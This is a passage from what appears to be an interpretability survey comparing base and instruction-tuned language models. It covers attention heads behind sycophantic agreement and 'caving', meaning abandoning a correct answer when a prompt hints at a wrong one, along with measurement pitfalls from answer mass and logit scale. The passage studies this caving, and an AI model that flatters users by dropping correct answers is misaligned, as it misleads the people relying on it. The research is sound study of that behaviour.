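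*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* compares attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version by how much of the original logit difference each one restores. The late heads that retrieve an answer had almost identical effects in both models. The ten early heads that most strongly carried the user's opinion in the tuned model restored an average of 11.6% each there and 5.1% in the base model. This suggests that tuning amplified the opinion signal without changing answer retrieval. However, these ten heads were chosen because they were strongest in the tuned model, which favours that model, and across all early heads the slope of tuned effects against base effects was only 1.33. The models' different prompt formats may also explain some of the gap.

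A tuned model can also show a larger absolute effect because its overall preference is stronger. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies backup neurons, which compensate when researchers disable other neurons. All four backup neurons it compares acted as backups in both the base and tuned models. In one comparison, the overall preference score was −8.4 in the tuned model and −2.0 in the base model, so the tuned model's backups had a larger preference to counteract.

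### How answer mass distorts the comparison

Suppose a base model gives Canberra a probability of 0.03 and Sydney 0.01, while its tuned version gives them 0.72 and 0.24. The answer mass is 0.04 in the base model and 0.96 in the tuned one, but Canberra is three times as probable as Sydney in both. Now suppose a researcher disables one component that adds 2 to Canberra's logit in each model.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
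|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 0.030 → 0.004 | 0.72 → 0.26 |
| Change in percentage points | −2.6 | −46 |
| Change relative to the starting probability | −86% | −64% |
| KL divergence, whole vocabulary | 0.034 | 0.466 |
| KL divergence within the answers | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| Logit difference | 1.10 → −0.90 | 1.10 → −0.90 |

The component does exactly the same thing in both models. Its effect looks 18 times as large in the tuned model when measured in percentage points, and 14 times as large when measured by KL divergence, but it is larger in the base model when measured relative to the starting probability. Prakash and colleagues used this relative measure to find their circuits. Their prompts end with "Box F contains the", which an object naturally completes, so answer mass was probably less of a problem than it would be with a test question.

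The logit difference gives the right result in this example, but it ignores answer mass, so it cannot detect what tuning changed. Adding 6.36 to both cities' logits turns the base model's probabilities into the tuned model's.

Logit shifts will also differ between the base and tuned models if tuning changes the scale of the logits, as it often does. In experiments by Owusu and colleagues, a high irrelevant number shifted the logit difference by 0.31 in the Llama base model and 1.41 in the tuned one. But the shift in the expected answer, computed from renormalised probabilities, fell from 4.2% to 2.3% of the range of options. Answer mass cannot explain this, because both measures exclude it. This is probably because the tuned model favours its top answer by a much wider margin, as Yao and colleagues found in other tuned models, so a given logit shift moves less probability.

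Dividing each shift by the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs corrects for a change of scale. But it also hides a real change in strength that affects the component and the full difference equally. Researchers therefore also need to report the raw logit differences and the answer mass.

Why tuned models are more confident than base models remains unclear. Du and colleagues examined "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less certain without changing the order of its predictions. In every pair of base and tuned models, at least eight of the top ten entropy neurons were the same and had very similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence.

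Tuning does not always raise the answer mass. Pandere and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Gemma the same plain text, without a chat format. The base version always gave one of the two expected answers, but the tuned version gave neither on 48 of 870 prompts. The tuned version also followed the false claim 50 percentage points less often than the base version, and these 48 prompts account for at most 6 of those points.

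### A new mechanism, or an old one that now reaches the output?

If a tuned model shows a behaviour that its base model lacks, tuning may have built a new mechanism, or the base model may already have had the mechanism but rarely answered in a way that revealed it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tried to separate these explanations for "caving" in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. A model caves when it abandons a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B."

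In chat format, instruction tuning seemed to increase caving (abandoning a correct answer) in four of six model families. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. When both base and tuned models read plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four families that had shown it, and tuning significantly reduced caving in four of the six.

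They also made a base model answer in chat format without changing its weights. On questions where a tuned model caved, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B caved from 22% to 69%. In a larger test, patching six heads reversed about half of the changed answers. Because the weights did not change, the base model must already have had those heads and the ability to use them. The same texts written as question-answer pairs without chat roles did not increase the effect of the hints.

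About 200 general assistant examples, none containing hints, were enough to raise the base model's caving to at least the level of a model tuned on 939,000 examples. Patching eight heads previously found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's weights that control what the relevant heads attend to and what they output into tuned models, and caving barely changed. The difference between the models therefore does not lie in those weights, although the copied heads still received input from tuned layers.

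These experiments suggest a set of measurements for other behaviours:

| Measurement | Expected if the mechanism is old | Expected if it is new |
|---|---|---|
| prompt the base model until its answer mass is high | the behaviour appears, and the same components cause it | the behaviour stays absent |
| copy the components' weights from the base model into the tuned one | the behaviour continues | the behaviour weakens or disappears |
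| compare answer mass and rescaled logit differences | answer mass rises, but the components' effect on the choice is similar | the components affect the choice only after tuning |
| search the base model's activations for the same feature | the feature is present | the feature is absent |

No single result is decisive. A base model may fail because the prompt is poor, and copied weights may fail because they receive unfamiliar input. A feature can also seem absent when it is only weak. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models at once. It shows that a common training penalty, which favours small vectors, can shrink a feature's base-model vector to zero even though the feature is present in the base model. Most of the features that seemed to exist only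 in the chat model had problems of this kind.

The prompt can strongly affect whether a base model shows a behaviour. In a further test reported in the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests after a simple "User" and "Assistant" prompt. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of the refusals were statements that the model did not understand or could not help.

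The evidence that tuning redirects existing mechanisms is strongest for caving, object tracking and conflicts between the prompt and stored facts, where the same heads remain important. But redirecting them can still involve a substantial internal change. Gupta and colleagues found that a final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after that stage. For hints that suggested an answer, the swap moved the hint's effect in each version 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other, while answers without hints stayed correct. So this stage changed how the models process the hint, and the stronger effect didn't come only from answering more often.

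There is also evidence that tuning adds new parts, including the additional heads for object tracking and the representations of facts that base models often could not use. How much of the original circuit remains depends on the training method. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an already tuned model, on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original attention heads than training on example answers, and the model forgot less. The KL divergence between the models' outputs did not show this difference, so a small change in output is not good evidence that the original circuit remains.
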